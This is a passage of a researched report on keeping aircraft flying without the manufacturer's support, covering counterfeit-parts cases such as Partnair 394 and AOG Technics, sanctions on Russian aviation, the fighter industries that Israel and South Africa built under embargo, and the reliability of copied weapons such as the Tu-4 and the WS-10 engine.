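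Lapaiev relies largely on Ukrainian sources. The bombers have also been flying long combat missions, so their losses can't be attributed to age alone. The Yak-40 would be a better comparison for the civilian Antonovs, but only about 15 are still flying, so one crash more or less would greatly change its accident rate.

### Soviet aircraft abroad

Export customers had always depended on a foreign designer. According to Sovenko in the *Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine*, over 22,000 Antonovs were built, and more than 1,500 of them went to over 50 countries. That is roughly 30 aircraft per country, too few for most customers to maintain a serious engineering organisation of their own.

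India was an exception. It had a huge MiG fleet, and a state company, Hindustan Aeronautics, built many of the fighters under licence. India still lost hundreds of MiGs in accidents that killed many pilots. Human error and technical defects contributed to the losses.

Lost support can explain only part of India's MiG-21 accident record. The break-up of the Soviet Union disrupted the supply of parts, but many of the accidents happened before 1991, and the MiG bureau remained in a friendly country. India also had no advanced jet trainer until 2008, so young pilots had to move from much slower aircraft to the MiG-21, a fighter that landed very fast and left little room for error.

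In much of Africa, where small airlines took on many former Soviet freighters, weak oversight is a problem whatever the aircraft. The European Union banned Angola's national carrier, TAAG, in July 2007, although TAAG flew Boeings that their maker still supported. In November 2008 it extended the ban to every airline certified in Angola, according to a regulation on EUR-Lex. TAAG came off the EU's air safety list in 2019. In late 2025 the European Commission was still asking Angola's regulator for documents showing the basis on which it had issued airlines' operating certificates, according to Europalov.

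## What goes wrong with unapproved and counterfeit parts?

Bad aircraft parts can cause crashes, but investigators have rarely proved that one did. An unapproved part lacks valid proof that it was made, stored and repaired to the approved standard. It may be a counterfeit, or a genuine part whose papers are missing. When airlines with the maker's full support buy such parts, it is usually by mistake. An airline under embargo may have little choice but to buy them, and it can no longer ask the maker which parts are good.

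### How airlines trace a part

The English judge Picken (2026), in *R v Jose Zamora Sentencing Remarks*, explains how aircraft parts are documented. When a factory finishes a new part, an approved inspector checks it and signs an authorised release certificate. The certificate lists who made the part, what it is, its serial number if the rules require one, and the approval under which the factory works. It also has a tracking number, and the factory keeps a copy, so an airline that doubts a certificate can ask the factory to look for the matching copy. A workshop that repairs the part issues a new certificate for that work, and other papers record the part's age and previous owners.

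Mechanics are not allowed to fit a part without a suitable certificate, even if the part is genuine, because two parts that look the same can have very different histories. Suppose a regulator limits a turbine disc to 20,000 flights. A disc that has made 19,500 may look just like one that has made 5,000, and without papers nobody can tell how soon to scrap it.

But many parts without papers are safe. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Bogus Parts* (1994), the head of an American mechanics' association said that companies held millions of parts without proper documents, many of them known to be sound. Government auditors concluded that about 39 percent of the stock at one FAA depot was unapproved, though the FAA disputed their criteria.

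The Flight Safety Foundation describes several kinds of bad part:

| Kind of part | What may be wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | Nobody can vouch for its history after the theft | A Miami supplier lost more than $1 million of stock to thieves in 1992 |
| Time-expired | It has used up its safe life, even if it looks sound | Dealers could buy scrapped helicopter parts for $1 and resell them for about $1,000 |
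| Badly stored | Damp, dirt or age has damaged it | Surplus bearings on sale in the 1960s were often dirty or deteriorated |
| Wrongly repaired | The repair has weakened it or changed its size | Loose bushings in a Bell 212 helicopter could have jammed the main rotor controls |
| Counterfeit | The material, hardness or finish is wrong | A German company shipped over 100,000 poor brake parts stamped with another company's serial numbers |

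Theft can put a second bad part into circulation. A former president of the Miami supplier said that thieves often took a new part and left a scrapped one on the shelf in its place. Fraudulent repairs can be just as hard to spot. One of the foundation's safety auditors recalled a workshop in the same building as the FAA's regional office that charged for overhauls when it had only cleaned and painted the parts.

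### Partnair Flight 394

On 8 September 1989, a Convair 580 propeller plane flying from Oslo to Hamburg broke up and fell into the sea off Denmark, killing all 55 people on board. The passengers worked for a Norwegian shipping company, which had chartered the flight from a small airline called Partnair.

The trouble began in 1986, when a Canadian workshop, Kelowna Flightcraft, replaced the four pins and sleeves that attached the tail fin to the fuselage. Norwegian investigators, whose report the Flight Safety Foundation summarises, found that all four sleeves and two of the pins were too soft, with little more than half the required strength. They were made of the correct metal, so the maker had probably failed to harden them after machining. Their dimensions were also correct, so a mechanic could not have found the fault by measuring them.

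The soft metal wore away, leaving gaps in the joints that let the fin vibrate. The vibration became more frequent and lasted longer as the wear increased. It shook the flight recorder in the tail enough to draw a double line on the recording foil, but the crew could not tell it from the tail's normal shaking.

Kelowna missed a chance to find the problem in July 1989. Its mechanics were supposed to take out the pins and look for cracks, which would have exposed severe wear in all four joints. Instead, they used ultrasound with the pins still in place. Partnair's inspector refused to approve this check and postponed the inspection, as the rules allowed. The mechanics noticed metal particles coming from one joint, so they replaced that joint's pin and sleeve but left the other three sets. The vibration almost stopped at first, then returned on 15 of the aircraft's last 24 flights.

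On the final flight, the vibration turned into flutter, in which airflow bends a structure, the structure springs back too far, and each swing increases the load on the next. The flutter destroyed the rudder and elevators, the crew lost control, and both wings then broke downwards. A small generator in the tail may have made the vibration worse, because someone had mended its front support with a badly welded piece of iron, and that piece had already broken.

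The official finding in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Convair CV-580 LN-PAA, Friday 8 September 1989* attributes the crash both to the inferior pins and sleeves and to the substandard way mechanics installed and inspected them. Better maintenance would probably have prevented the crash even with the bad parts.

The investigators never established that these parts were counterfeit, though popular accounts often call them that. Kelowna had used five suppliers since 1984, and before 1987 it kept no record of which supplier each part came from. The investigators therefore couldn't tell whether the soft parts came from a fraudster or from a careless but legitimate factory. They also couldn't find other aircraft with parts from the same batch.

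Partnair was under no embargo, so the crash shows what can happen to an airline that is free to buy approved parts. But its aircraft wasn't well supported. The plane was 36 years old and had changed owners and been modified so many times that its maintenance instructions no longer matched it. Partnair was also close to bankruptcy and had delayed repairs to keep flying.

### AOG Technics

AOG Technics was a British parts broker that Jose Zamora ran from his home in Surrey. Between January 2019 and July 2023, he sold 60,234 engine parts with false certificates for about £6.9 million. Most were for the CFM56, an engine used on older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. They included small parts such as bolts, seals and washers.

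At first, Zamora altered apparently genuine certificates. An employee of the Portuguese airline TAP sent him about 140, and he changed the details to match the parts he was selling. From April 2020 he forged his own, using an editable copy of a certificate from Safran, the French company that makes the CFM56 engine with GE. He also seems to have invented several members of staff, including a quality director who wrote to customers.

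TAP exposed the fraud almost by accident. In early 2023 its engineers were discussing with CFM, the joint venture of Safran and GE, which version of a turbine damper was correct. In June they mentioned that they had bought some dampers from AOG with a Safran certificate. Safran checked the signature and replied that the person named was not an employee. By mid-July Safran had confirmed that AOG's other certificates were also forged, and TAP had told the British regulator. The American, British and European regulators issued alerts, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *SFO secures 4-year prison sentence for aircraft parts fraud*.

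In September 2023 the High Court in London ordered AOG to hand over its sales records. Insurance Journal's *GE, Safran Find Bogus Parts on More Jet Engines in AOG Probe* (2023) reports that CFM examined the records and counted 145 engines with AOG parts. That was less than 1 percent of the 22,600 CFM56 engines in service. TAP had fitted AOG parts to 52 engines, some of them belonging to other airlines. American Airlines had never dealt with AOG directly, but it found 28 engines with AOG parts it had bought from other suppliers.

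Zamora pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025. On 23 February 2026 Picken sentenced him to four years and eight months in prison and banned him from running a company for eight years. The judge postponed decisions on compensation and confiscation. The known losses came to £39.3 million, nearly six times what customers had paid for the parts. American Airlines lost the most, about $29 million, over half of it on renting replacement engines. The defence argued that some of these costs might overlap, but the total also left out several customers' losses.

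*AOG Technics Fraudster Gets Prison Sentence* (Broderick, 2026) reports that nobody linked the parts to any incident in service. Zamora said he had believed the parts were airworthy, and Picken replied that nobody could know that without genuine documents. The lack of incidents is only mildly reassuring, because TAP removed its AOG parts no more than about 15 months after it began buying them, and Partnair's soft pins held for longer than that, three years.

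### How parts reach Russia

An airline cut off by a manufacturer can still get genuine parts through parallel imports, bought through intermediaries without the maker's consent. In March 2022, China refused to supply Western-approved parts to Russia. A senior Russian airworthiness official then said the industry would probably turn to unofficial channels in countries such as Turkey and India, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

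American court cases partly show how this trade works. In August 2026 a Florida jury convicted Alexander Mamonov, a former Aeroflot employee, of illegally exporting more than $900,000 of aircraft parts to Russia. IANS's *Russian convicted of smuggling US jet parts* (2026) reports that he and a partner told American suppliers the parts were going to countries including China and the United Arab Emirates. Prosecutors have also accused three employees of an Ohio company of exporting $2 million of parts, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia’s airlines face growing crisis as sanctions strangle aircraft maintenance*. In October 2026 a court sentenced the former president of the Kansas avionics company KanRus to 18 months in prison for similar shipments (Ryan, *Kansas Avionics Company Owner Sentenced Over Russian Exports*, 2026).

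Most of these parts were probably genuine, since the smugglers bought them from American suppliers. But these cases are a poor guide to what brokers elsewhere sell to Russian airlines. Smugglers also have to lie about where a part is going, so its papers may become unreliable even if the part itself is sound.

Buying parts abroad seems to have reduced the need to strip other aircraft. An analyst told Novaya Gazeta Europe that this cannibalisation slowed in 2023 as parallel imports grew, and added, "As long as there's money, there's supply." Iran's smugglers had far fewer F-14 parts to draw on.

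### Russia's rules on substitute parts

In October 2022, Russia's transport ministry moved to allow non-original aircraft parts, in addition to the parts certified by foreign authorities that Russia already accepted. According to a note quoted in Meduza's *Russian transport ministry to allow non original spare parts for plane repairs* (2022), starting production in Russia would take longer than many existing parts would last.

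Substitute parts are not necessarily worse than the originals. The FAA's Parts Manufacturer Approval scheme lets independent companies make replacement parts if they can show that the parts meet FAA standards. Even airlines with the original manufacturer's full support use them. Their safety depends on how strictly the regulator tests the parts and inspects the factory.

An expert told The Insider that he doubted Russia would be strict and thought the ministry's draft would let airlines buy parts from almost anyone. He warned that Iran had received poor-quality, overpriced parts from China. He was predicting what might happen in Russia and did not report any failures there.

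Some Russian lawmakers had similar worries. In February 2025 the lower house gave a first reading to a bill that would create a Russian version of the American scheme. Aviacionline's *Russia advances legislation for domestic production of aircraft spare parts* reports that the bill's explanatory note warned of a "gray market of non-authentic components" and said airlines could fit an imported part with Chinese quality papers more easily than a Russian-made one. The senators behind the bill had worked on it with Yakovlev, a Russian aircraft maker with a commercial interest in better terms for domestic parts.

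### When nobody can ask the maker

Russian airlines have lost the check that exposed AOG, which was asking the maker whether a part's certificate was genuine. EASA applies the ban on technical help even to safety information, so a European maker that confirmed a certificate would probably break the ban. An airline might not want to ask anyway, because the serial number could lead investigators to the intermediary who sold it the part.

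Makers also find bad parts that an airline would miss. In 1991 a United Airlines mechanic became suspicious of a metal spacer for a Pratt & Whitney engine and sent it to the company. Its engineers found the spacer was a third as hard as it should have been and would have failed after about 600 hours instead of 6,000. Pratt & Whitney warned its other customers, who found 30 more.

If a Russian mechanic found the same spacer today, a good laboratory could measure its hardness, but the airline would need to know what the hardness should be. It could compare the spacer with one it knew to be genuine. The airline could then warn other Russian airlines through Rosaviatsia, but it probably couldn't find out who else had bought from the same source abroad.

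Published warnings are still useful. A Russian airline could read the European notice about AOG and search its own records for the company's name. But following the notice also meant asking the organisation named on each certificate whether the certificate was real, and a Russian airline would be unlikely to get an answer.

### How often do bad parts cause accidents?

American investigators linked bad parts to 14 accidents and incidents between 1984 and 1992, in which four people died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The United States had more than 20,000 civil aircraft accidents in those nine years, so bad parts had a known role in fewer than one in a thousand. In the most serious case involving a passenger airline, the nose gear of a Dash 7 carrying 42 passengers collapsed on landing in 1990, but nobody was hurt. An FAA official concluded that bogus parts were "not a big safety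 problem".

The true number is probably higher. Bernard Loeb, a senior American accident investigator, said that fire and impact could destroy the evidence that a part was bad. Corrosion, ordinary wear or poor maintenance may explain a break equally well, even if the broken part survives. Norwegian investigators recovered about 90 percent of the Partnair aircraft, including the worn pins. If the pins had stayed on the seabed, the investigators might have learned that the tail fluttered but not why.

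Nobody knows how many bad parts are in use, so nobody can work out how often they fail. Airlines with parts from AOG Technics didn't know they had them until Safran checked the paperwork.

Counts of Russian incidents can't fill this gap, because they rarely include which part failed or where it came from. Novaya Gazeta Europe found that at least 72 of Russia's 817 foreign-made airliners had malfunctioned by late 2023 after unauthorised companies repaired them with parts of unknown origin. But many of the other 745 probably had similar repairs, and the newspaper did not compare the two groups.

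## Can an embargoed state build its own support industry?

Israel, South Africa, Iran and Pakistan all lost a foreign maker's support for their fighters, and all four kept at least some of those aircraft flying. None replaced everything the maker had supplied. Israel came closest, because it already had trained engineers when France cut it off and soon found another foreign supplier. Jet engines were the hardest thing to replace.

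| Country and cut-off | Skills at the start | First major result | Outside help that continued | What it did not master |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1967 | Had built French jets under licence | Its own version of the Mirage after 4 years | American engines, parts and money | A modern fighter engine |
| South Africa, 1977 | Had built Italian jets and assembled French ones | Rebuilt Mirages after 9 years | Israeli technology and engineers | Fighter engines and new fighters |
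| Iran, 1979 | Had repair plants set up with Western help | Slower overhauls from the start | Foreign technicians and smuggled parts | The F-14's advanced electronics |
| Pakistan, 1990 | Could overhaul French and Chinese fighters | A full F-16 upgrade only after about 20 years | American kits and a Turkish workshop | F-16 support without American help |

### Israel's head start

Israel had been building an aircraft industry for 14 years before it lost French support. *Independence or Dependence?*, Mangasarian's 1992 thesis on the arms industries of Israel, South Africa and Yugoslavia, traces it to Bedek, a repair company the state founded in 1953. By 1956 Bedek was repairing jet engines that Israel had previously sent to France. In 1960 it completed its first Fouga Magister, a French training jet, under a licence from the maker. Such a licence usually comes with drawings, tools and visits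 from the maker's engineers, so Bedek's staff could learn from practice as well as documents.

France imposed its embargo at the time of the Six-Day War in June 1967. It kept the 50 Mirage 5 fighters that Israel had ordered, a version that the French maker Dassault had developed at Israel's request. After an Israeli raid on Beirut airport in December 1968, France tightened the embargo and ended official support for the older Mirages that Israel already flew. Bedek, by then renamed Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI), built its own version of the Mirage 5, the Nesher. The Israeli air force received 61 of them, the first in May 1971.

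The effort was expensive. Mangasarian reports that Israel's defence spending rose from 11.8 to 17.4 percent, apparently of national output, between 1969 and 1972, when the country was investing heavily in its arms industry. But Israel was also fighting Egypt until 1970, so the new industry accounts for only part of the increase.

### The Frauenknecht affair

The best-known part of the Nesher's history is a theft. Alfred Frauenknecht was an engineer at Sulzer, a Swiss company that made the Mirage's Atar engine under French licence. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Swiss Oust Israeli Aide for Connection with Alleged Theft of Mirage Plans*, he confessed to selling Israel blueprints, models and tooling instructions. The Swiss attorney general said he had smuggled them across the Rhine by barge to Israeli agents in West Germany. NZPA-Reuter's *Mirage Plans* reported during his trial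 that the shipment filled 20 crates and contained some 200,000 documents weighing more than two tons.

In April 1971 a Swiss court sentenced Frauenknecht to four and a half years at hard labour. The judges found that Israel had paid him 860,000 Swiss francs, about $200,000, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Frauenknecht Gets 4 1/2 Years at Hard Labor*. The Reuters report gives only 85,000 francs, probably by mistake, since the attorney general had also named the higher sum. Frauenknecht, who was not Jewish, said he had felt morally obliged to help the Jewish people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alfred Frauenknecht; Convicted of Selling Jet Secrets to Israel*, published when he died in 1991.

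These documents can't explain the whole aircraft, because they mainly concerned the engine. Israel needed plans for the airframe too, and accounts differ on where it got them:

- The official Israeli account is that Israel already had a complete set of drawings before the embargo.
- The Jewish Virtual Library says Israel acquired the airframe blueprints privately from Dassault and used espionage only for the engine.
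- The military site 19FortyFive describes an account in which the blueprint story was partly a cover. In this version, the American company Rockwell made a deal with Dassault in January 1968, and separate European suppliers built the fuselages, wings and engines.

MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir* (2026) adds that David Ivry, a former commander of the Israeli air force, has played down the importance of the stolen blueprints. He pointed out that Israeli engineers had worked closely with the French on the Mirage's ground-attack features.

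Dassault probably gave Israel some help. The air force received its first Nesher only 20 months after Frauenknecht's arrest, which is very little time to start making a fighter and its engine from drawings alone. The trial proved that Israel bought the engine documents, but not that it depended on them. If Dassault did help, Israel kept some of the maker's support even after losing the French government's permission.

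### An American engine in a French airframe

Israel soon stopped relying on the Atar. The United States had begun supplying Israel with F-4 Phantoms, and IAI decided to put the Phantom's engine, the General Electric J79, into the Mirage airframe. The J79 was more powerful than the Atar, and Israel could build it under an American licence.

Changing the engine meant redesigning much of the aircraft. According to MiGFlug, IAI shortened and widened the rear fuselage, enlarged the air intakes, added another inlet for cooling and wrapped the engine in a titanium heat shield. A Mirage with the new engine first flew in September 1970. The production version, the Kfir, reached the air force in 1975. Israel built more than 200 Kfirs, over three times as many as Neshers.

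Opinions of the Kfir vary. Mangasarian quotes a critic who said that US Navy pilots found it "sluggish" and accused IAI of botching a simple job. MiGFlug, a commercial aviation site, is more favourable. It says that the US Marines, who used 13 Kfirs to play the enemy in training, flew more than 4,000 sorties in their first year (roughly 300 per aircraft), about twice the normal use of a combat aircraft. Israeli-led teams did the maintenance, so Israel could evidently support its own fighter well when American parts were available.

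Mangasarian found that 40 percent of the parts in Israel's J79 engines came from the United States. The engines wouldn't run without those parts, so the United States could have stopped Kfir production much as France had stopped the Mirage deliveries.

Israel had not escaped this dependence by the 1980s, when it tried to design a new fighter called the Lavi. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the United States paid $1.3 billion of the $1.5 billion Israel spent on development between 1980 and 1986. Israel also turned to American companies for the engine, the composite wings and the flight-control computers, which it could not develop alone. *The United States and the LAVI* (DeLoughry, 1990) puts total American aid at over $2 billion. Israel cancelled the Lavi in 1987 under American pressure and after bitter arguments at home.

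### South Africa's Cheetah

South Africa had more warning than Israel, because the UN called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963 but did not make it mandatory until 1977. *South Africa's Defense Industry* (CIA, 1989) found that private South African companies had obtained 127 licences from Western firms in 1961 alone. According to Mangasarian, more than 1,000 British and Italian engineers and technicians helped the Atlas aircraft factory start producing the Impala, an Italian-designed jet.

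Atlas then assembled 48 Mirage F1 fighters from French kits. It planned to make them itself next, but France cancelled that stage in 1977. South African workers therefore learned to put a modern fighter together, but not to make its most difficult parts.

In July 1986 South Africa unveiled the Cheetah, an older Mirage III with about half of its structure and equipment rebuilt. The changes included new wings, small extra wings called canards, modern electronics and in-flight refuelling equipment. The government presented the aircraft as the product of years of secret South African research.

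Much of the technology was Israeli. Mangasarian concludes that IAI had sold South Africa an upgrade package based on the Kfir. An Israeli cabinet minister said that nobody needed to be a genius to "see our fingerprints all over it". Airforce Technology reports that IAI cooperated on the conversions and supplied five more airframes. The deal was worth $1.7 billion, according to DIMSE, a database of Israeli military exports. Israel joined the sanctions against South Africa in 1987 but said it would honour existing contracts, and it treated this deal as one of them.

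Some South Africans still dispute the Israeli role. A retired air force officer wrote in 2018 that there was no record of Israel selling South Africa any Kfirs. A reader replied in BusinessLIVE's *Arms sales documented* (2018) that plenty of evidence showed Israel had helped with the Cheetah. Both could be right, since Israel may have sold the technology without selling complete Kfirs. The CIA thought South Africa would struggle to pass off a Kfir as a Cheetah, because the two aircraft looked different even from a distance.

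The Cheetah also kept a French engine that was too weak for it. The CIA's figures show why this mattered:

| Fighter | Weight | Engine thrust | Thrust as share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah with older engine | 30,000 lb | 13,670 lb | 46% |
| Cheetah with newer engine | 30,000 lb | 15,900 lb | 53% |
| MiG-23 | 35,000 lb | 27,500 lb | 79% |

By early 1989, a little over 11 years after the mandatory embargo began, the South African air force had about 20 Cheetahs. It had kept them out of the fighting in Angola because Cuban and Angolan pilots were flying MiG-23s there. A fighter loses speed in every hard turn and needs thrust to regain it. The Cheetah programme had modernised old fighters, but it had not given South Africa an aircraft that its air force trusted against the likely enemy.

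### Iran and Pakistan

Iran inherited repair plants as well as aircraft from the Shah. Iran Aircraft Industries did major repairs on fighters and airliners. The American company Textron had built a factory at Isfahan, and another plant serviced Italian and American helicopters. Iran could therefore overhaul many aircraft from the start, though by 1984 the work was slower than before the war with Iraq and relied partly on foreign technicians.

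Engines took much longer. In 2016, 37 years after the revolution, Iran unveiled a jet engine called the Owj, reportedly a copy of the General Electric J85, which powers the F-5 and dates from the 1950s. Iran says it can maintain the much larger engine of the F-14, but it has not shown that it can build one. Iran has published no reliable figure for what its aircraft industry has cost.

Pakistan made less effort to replace its American supplier. The United States cut off military aid in October 1990, when President George H. W. Bush could no longer certify that Pakistan had no nuclear bomb. Pakistan already had about 40 F-16s, and the United States kept another 28 that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan was cut off less completely than Iran, because the US government still let American companies sell it some spare parts in the early 1990s.

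Pakistan concentrated on the aircraft it could support. Its workshops at Kamra already overhauled French Mirages, and it bought 50 retired ones from Australia, some to fly and others to strip for parts. It also bought fighters from China. Pakistan couldn't give its F-16s a major upgrade until relations with the United States improved after 2001. A Turkish company began the work in 2010 with American kits. Waiting was cheaper than building an F-16 industry, but it worked only because the United States eventually changed its policy.

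### Did documents matter more than machines?

The stolen documents probably helped Israel more than its own Mirages could have. IAI could take a Mirage apart and measure every piece, but measurements don't show how a factory hardened the metal. The pins that led to the Partnair crash had the right dimensions but were far too soft. The tooling instructions in Frauenknecht's crates could supply some of this missing information. Mangasarian also notes that the stolen plans covered the Atar 9C, a slightly more advanced engine than the one in Israel's Mirages, so Israel could not have copied it from the engines it had.

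But a state needed people who had done similar work as well as documents. South Africa's 1971 agreement with France covered manufacture of the entire Mirage F1, including the engine. Whatever documents South Africa received, the CIA found in 1989 that Armscor, the state arms company, still lacked the expertise to build jet engines. Mangasarian cites reports that South Africa and Israel jointly produced the Cheetah's engine; if so, the Israelis probably did the harder part.

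The CIA expected South Africa to seek the plans for the Lavi, and predicted that the country would still struggle to make or buy an engine. South Africa cancelled its own planned fighter, the Carver, in 1991, when it had only an unfinished prototype.

South Africa also tried to hire people with experience, as some of Collins's laser laboratories had done. When Israel cancelled the Lavi, about 3,000 people on the project lost their jobs. South Africa tried to recruit about 600 of them, offering $5,000 to $7,000 a month. By 1989 at least 75 Israeli engineers had moved to South African aviation projects, according to an American television report that Mangasarian cites. But 75 engineers could hardly replace an industry, and only 9 percent of South African workers were skilled, compared with an average of 33 percent in other industrialised countries.

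### What made success more likely?

A second foreign supplier helped more than anything else. Israel replaced France with the United States, and South Africa replaced France with Israel. The foreign help extended to small components, though both governments liked to stress how much they made themselves. MERIP's *US Military Contractors in Israel* (1987) reports that in 1978 the Israeli electronics company Tadiran bought almost all its semiconductors and other components from the United States, because nobody else sold them to military standards.

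Mangasarian concludes that truly home-made weapons hardly existed in Israel, South Africa or Yugoslavia. He set a high standard because these countries wanted to be safe from embargoes, and he concedes that even Germany, Japan and Sweden import engines for their military aircraft. A state that only wants to keep its existing aircraft flying can succeed with much less, and by that standard both Israel and South Africa did well with their old Mirages.

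Part of the reason was that many countries flew the Mirage, so an isolated user could find second-hand aircraft, parts and experienced engineers outside France. Israel got engine plans from Switzerland, South Africa got technology from Israel, and Pakistan got whole aircraft from Australia. Iran had no such options for its F-14s, which were much rarer.

A large fleet also makes a support industry more affordable. Suppose an engine test rig costs $50 million. That adds $500,000 per aircraft to the support costs of a fleet of 100, but $2.5 million per aircraft for a fleet of 20. Exports can spread these costs further. *Israel's Defense Industry*, a 1991 study from the US Office of Technology Assessment, shows that exports rose from 47 percent of the industry's sales in 1985 to 59 percent in 1989, as the Israeli government cut its own orders.

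The Kfir contributed less to those exports than Israel had hoped because its American engine gave Washington a veto over foreign sales. The Carter administration used that veto to block a sale of 24 Kfirs to Ecuador worth about $150 million.

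## How reliable are copies of foreign weapons made without the designer?

Copied weapons often start out less reliable than the originals, but they can improve a great deal. Around 2010, China's WS-10 fighter engine reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flight hours, while the Russian engine it was meant to replace could run for 400. By December 2026 China was using the WS-10 in several of its main fighters, including one that flies from aircraft carriers.

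A country that copies a foreign weapon has to make every part, often after studying only a few examples, while a country that keeps embargoed aircraft flying at least has working originals.

| Copy | Model for it | Time taken | Early faults | Reliability against the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 bomber, Soviet | American B-29 | About 2 years to first flight in 1947 | Engine and propeller failures | No good figures |
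| K-13 missile, Soviet | American Sidewinder | About 3 years, to 1961 | Mostly those of the original | No good figures |
| WS-10 engine, Chinese | Mainly the CFM56 airliner engine | 10 to 20 years from first run to regular use | Short life, low thrust, slow response | 30 hours between overhauls, against 400 for its Russian rival |

### What can engineers learn by taking a weapon apart?

Engineers can measure a weapon's parts, see how they fit together and find out roughly what metals they contain. It is much harder to tell how far a copied part can safely differ from the original. If a shaft measures 50.02 mm, the designer may have asked for 50 mm and allowed an error of 0.05 mm, or may have wanted 50.02 mm and allowed almost no error. In a jet engine, a difference of a tenth of a millimetre can matter, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019).

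A laboratory cannot work out the temperatures and cooling times of a turbine blade's heat treatment by examining the blade's crystals under a microscope. The copier has to experiment until a blade looks right, then run it for hundreds of hours to see whether it cracks. The original maker has records of which earlier blades broke and what its engineers changed afterwards.

Copiers may also be unable to tell why the designer made a particular choice. An odd bracket might stop a dangerous vibration, or it might be left over from an older version. A copier who doesn't know which has to either keep the bracket or risk removing it.

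Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. Gilli and Gilli describe how the United States tried to remake Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, after most of the people who made it in the 1980s had left. Few records of the process survived, and the work took ten years and more than $90 million.

Spies can supply some of the missing information. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them. Software is easier to steal intact, since a thief can copy a file exactly.

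### The Tu-4

The Soviet Union copied the B-29 because it needed long-range bombers and the United States had twice refused to supply them. In 1944 several B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japan. The Soviet Union was still neutral towards Japan, so it interned them. Three reached Moscow, where engineers dismantled one, flew another for tests and training, and kept the third as a reference.

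Stalin told the designer Andrei Tupolev to put aside his own bomber and copy the American B-29. About 900 factories and institutes took part, and they produced 105,000 drawings in the first year. Stalin's officials wanted an exact copy, and engineers needed a general's permission even to use Soviet parachutes. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than five years after the B-29, and was in large-scale service by 1949.

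The metal caused trouble because American sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres. A sheet one-sixteenth of an inch thick measures 1.59 mm, so a factory with only 1.5 mm and 2 mm sheet would have to make that panel about 6 percent too thin or 26 percent too heavy. Tupolev's engineers recalculated much of the structure, and officials accepted smaller strength margins than Soviet rules normally required. The prototype was only 340 kg heavier than a B-29, or about 1 percent.

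The Soviet Union used an engine it already had in development, a distant relative of an American design it had once built under licence, instead of copying the original aircraft's engine. It therefore avoided what was probably the hardest part of the job. Engines and propellers still failed during testing, and engineers kept changing the aircraft's equipment throughout its service.

Soviet factories built 847 Tu-4s, copies of the American B-29, which would have made little sense if the aircraft had been extremely unreliable. The Soviet air force withdrew them in the 1960s because jets had made them obsolete. China, which received 12, fitted new turboprop engines to 11 of them in the early 1970s and flew the last one until 1988. This long service shows that people could maintain the Tu-4, but not how often it broke down compared with a B-29.

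### The K-13

The Sidewinder, a small heat-seeking missile, entered American service in 1956. Two years later, during fighting between China and Taiwan, one reportedly lodged in a Chinese MiG without exploding. China passed it to the Soviet Union, which had its own version, the K-13, in service by 1961.

The K-13 shared the early Sidewinder's weaknesses. A pilot had to get behind the target, where the missile could detect the hot exhaust, and fire from no more than about 3.5 km away. Fewer than one in five of the Sidewinders that American crews fired in Vietnam brought down an aircraft. The K-13 could therefore have missed most of the time and still been a faithful copy. Hit rates also depend on the pilot and the target, so they are a poor measure of how well a factory made the missile.

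China later reverse-engineered the K-13 to make the PL-2, which entered service only in the 1970s. The Soviet Union had taken about three years to copy much the same missile. Political turmoil in China probably explains some of the delay, but the difference suggests that copying time depends on the copier's industry as well as the weapon.

### The J-11B and its engine

China had much more help with the J-11B fighter. In the late 1990s China began building Russian Su-27s under licence, and Russian experts taught Chinese workers to assemble them and to make some of the materials. In 2004 China broke off the agreement so that it could develop its own version, the J-11B. *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a study from the US National Defense University, judged the J-11B roughly equal to the fighters of advanced air forces, but found that it still relied on Russian engines.

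The WS-10, the engine meant to replace them, took much longer. China based it mainly on the CFM56, an airliner engine. A fighter engine has to change power much more suddenly than an airliner's, so copying the CFM56 gave Chinese engineers only part of what they needed.

Early WS-10 engines were weaker than advertised and slower to build up thrust than the Russian AL-31. In April 2009 the head of AVIC, the state aircraft company, called their quality unsatisfactory. Reports the following year said they needed an overhaul every 30 hours. A fighter that flew 150 hours a year would therefore need each engine overhauled five times a year, compared with once every two to three years for the Russian engine.

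The figure is second-hand and may describe only the worst batches, but other evidence also suggests poor reliability. The National Interest's *The One Enormous Problem Tailing the Chinese Air Force* reports that China's copies of Russian engines in the 1990s and 2000s had extremely short lives and less power than the originals. It attributes this to a lack of trade secrets, test data and people with experience making the engines.

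### How good are Chinese engines now?

AVIC began a general effort to improve quality control in 2011, and Chinese media reported that factories built 266 WS-10 engines for the J-11 programme between 2010 and 2012. Progress was uneven. China put its own engines in the J-20 stealth fighter, but three of the four J-20s at the 2018 Zhuhai air show had gone back to Russian ones. Yeo (2021) reported in *China preps rollout of a new carrier-based fighter jet* that China flew two J-20s with Chinese engines at the 2021 show.

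China still depended heavily on Russian engines the following year. Experts quoted in *Dependence on Russian Aircraft Engines Could Prompt China to ‘Fix Their … Problem’* (Mahshie, 2022) warned that up to 40 percent of Chinese fighters could be affected if Russia stopped supplying or servicing engines.

The latest step is the J-15T, a carrier fighter. China developed the original J-15 from a Soviet prototype bought from Ukraine after Russia refused to sell it finished aircraft, according to Lenta.ru's *Стремление Китая отказаться от российских АЛ-31Ф оценили* (2026). In December 2026 China exhibited a navy unit's J-15T fitted with Chinese WS-10 engines instead of Russian ones. 蕃新聞's *編號「040081」殲-15T現身珠海 陸自產「海太行」發動機曝光* (2026) explains that carrier engines must cope with salt, humidity and violent take-offs and landings. It adds that the J-16, the J-10C and some J-20s already use WS-10-family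 engines.

The J-10C is the most informative of these because it has only one engine. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli pointed out that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the chance on each flight, a fleet making 10,000 flights a year would have about ten failures, most of which could destroy the aircraft. A twin-engine fighter can usually land on its remaining engine. China first used the WS-10 widely in the twin-engine J-11B and only later trusted it in the J-10C.

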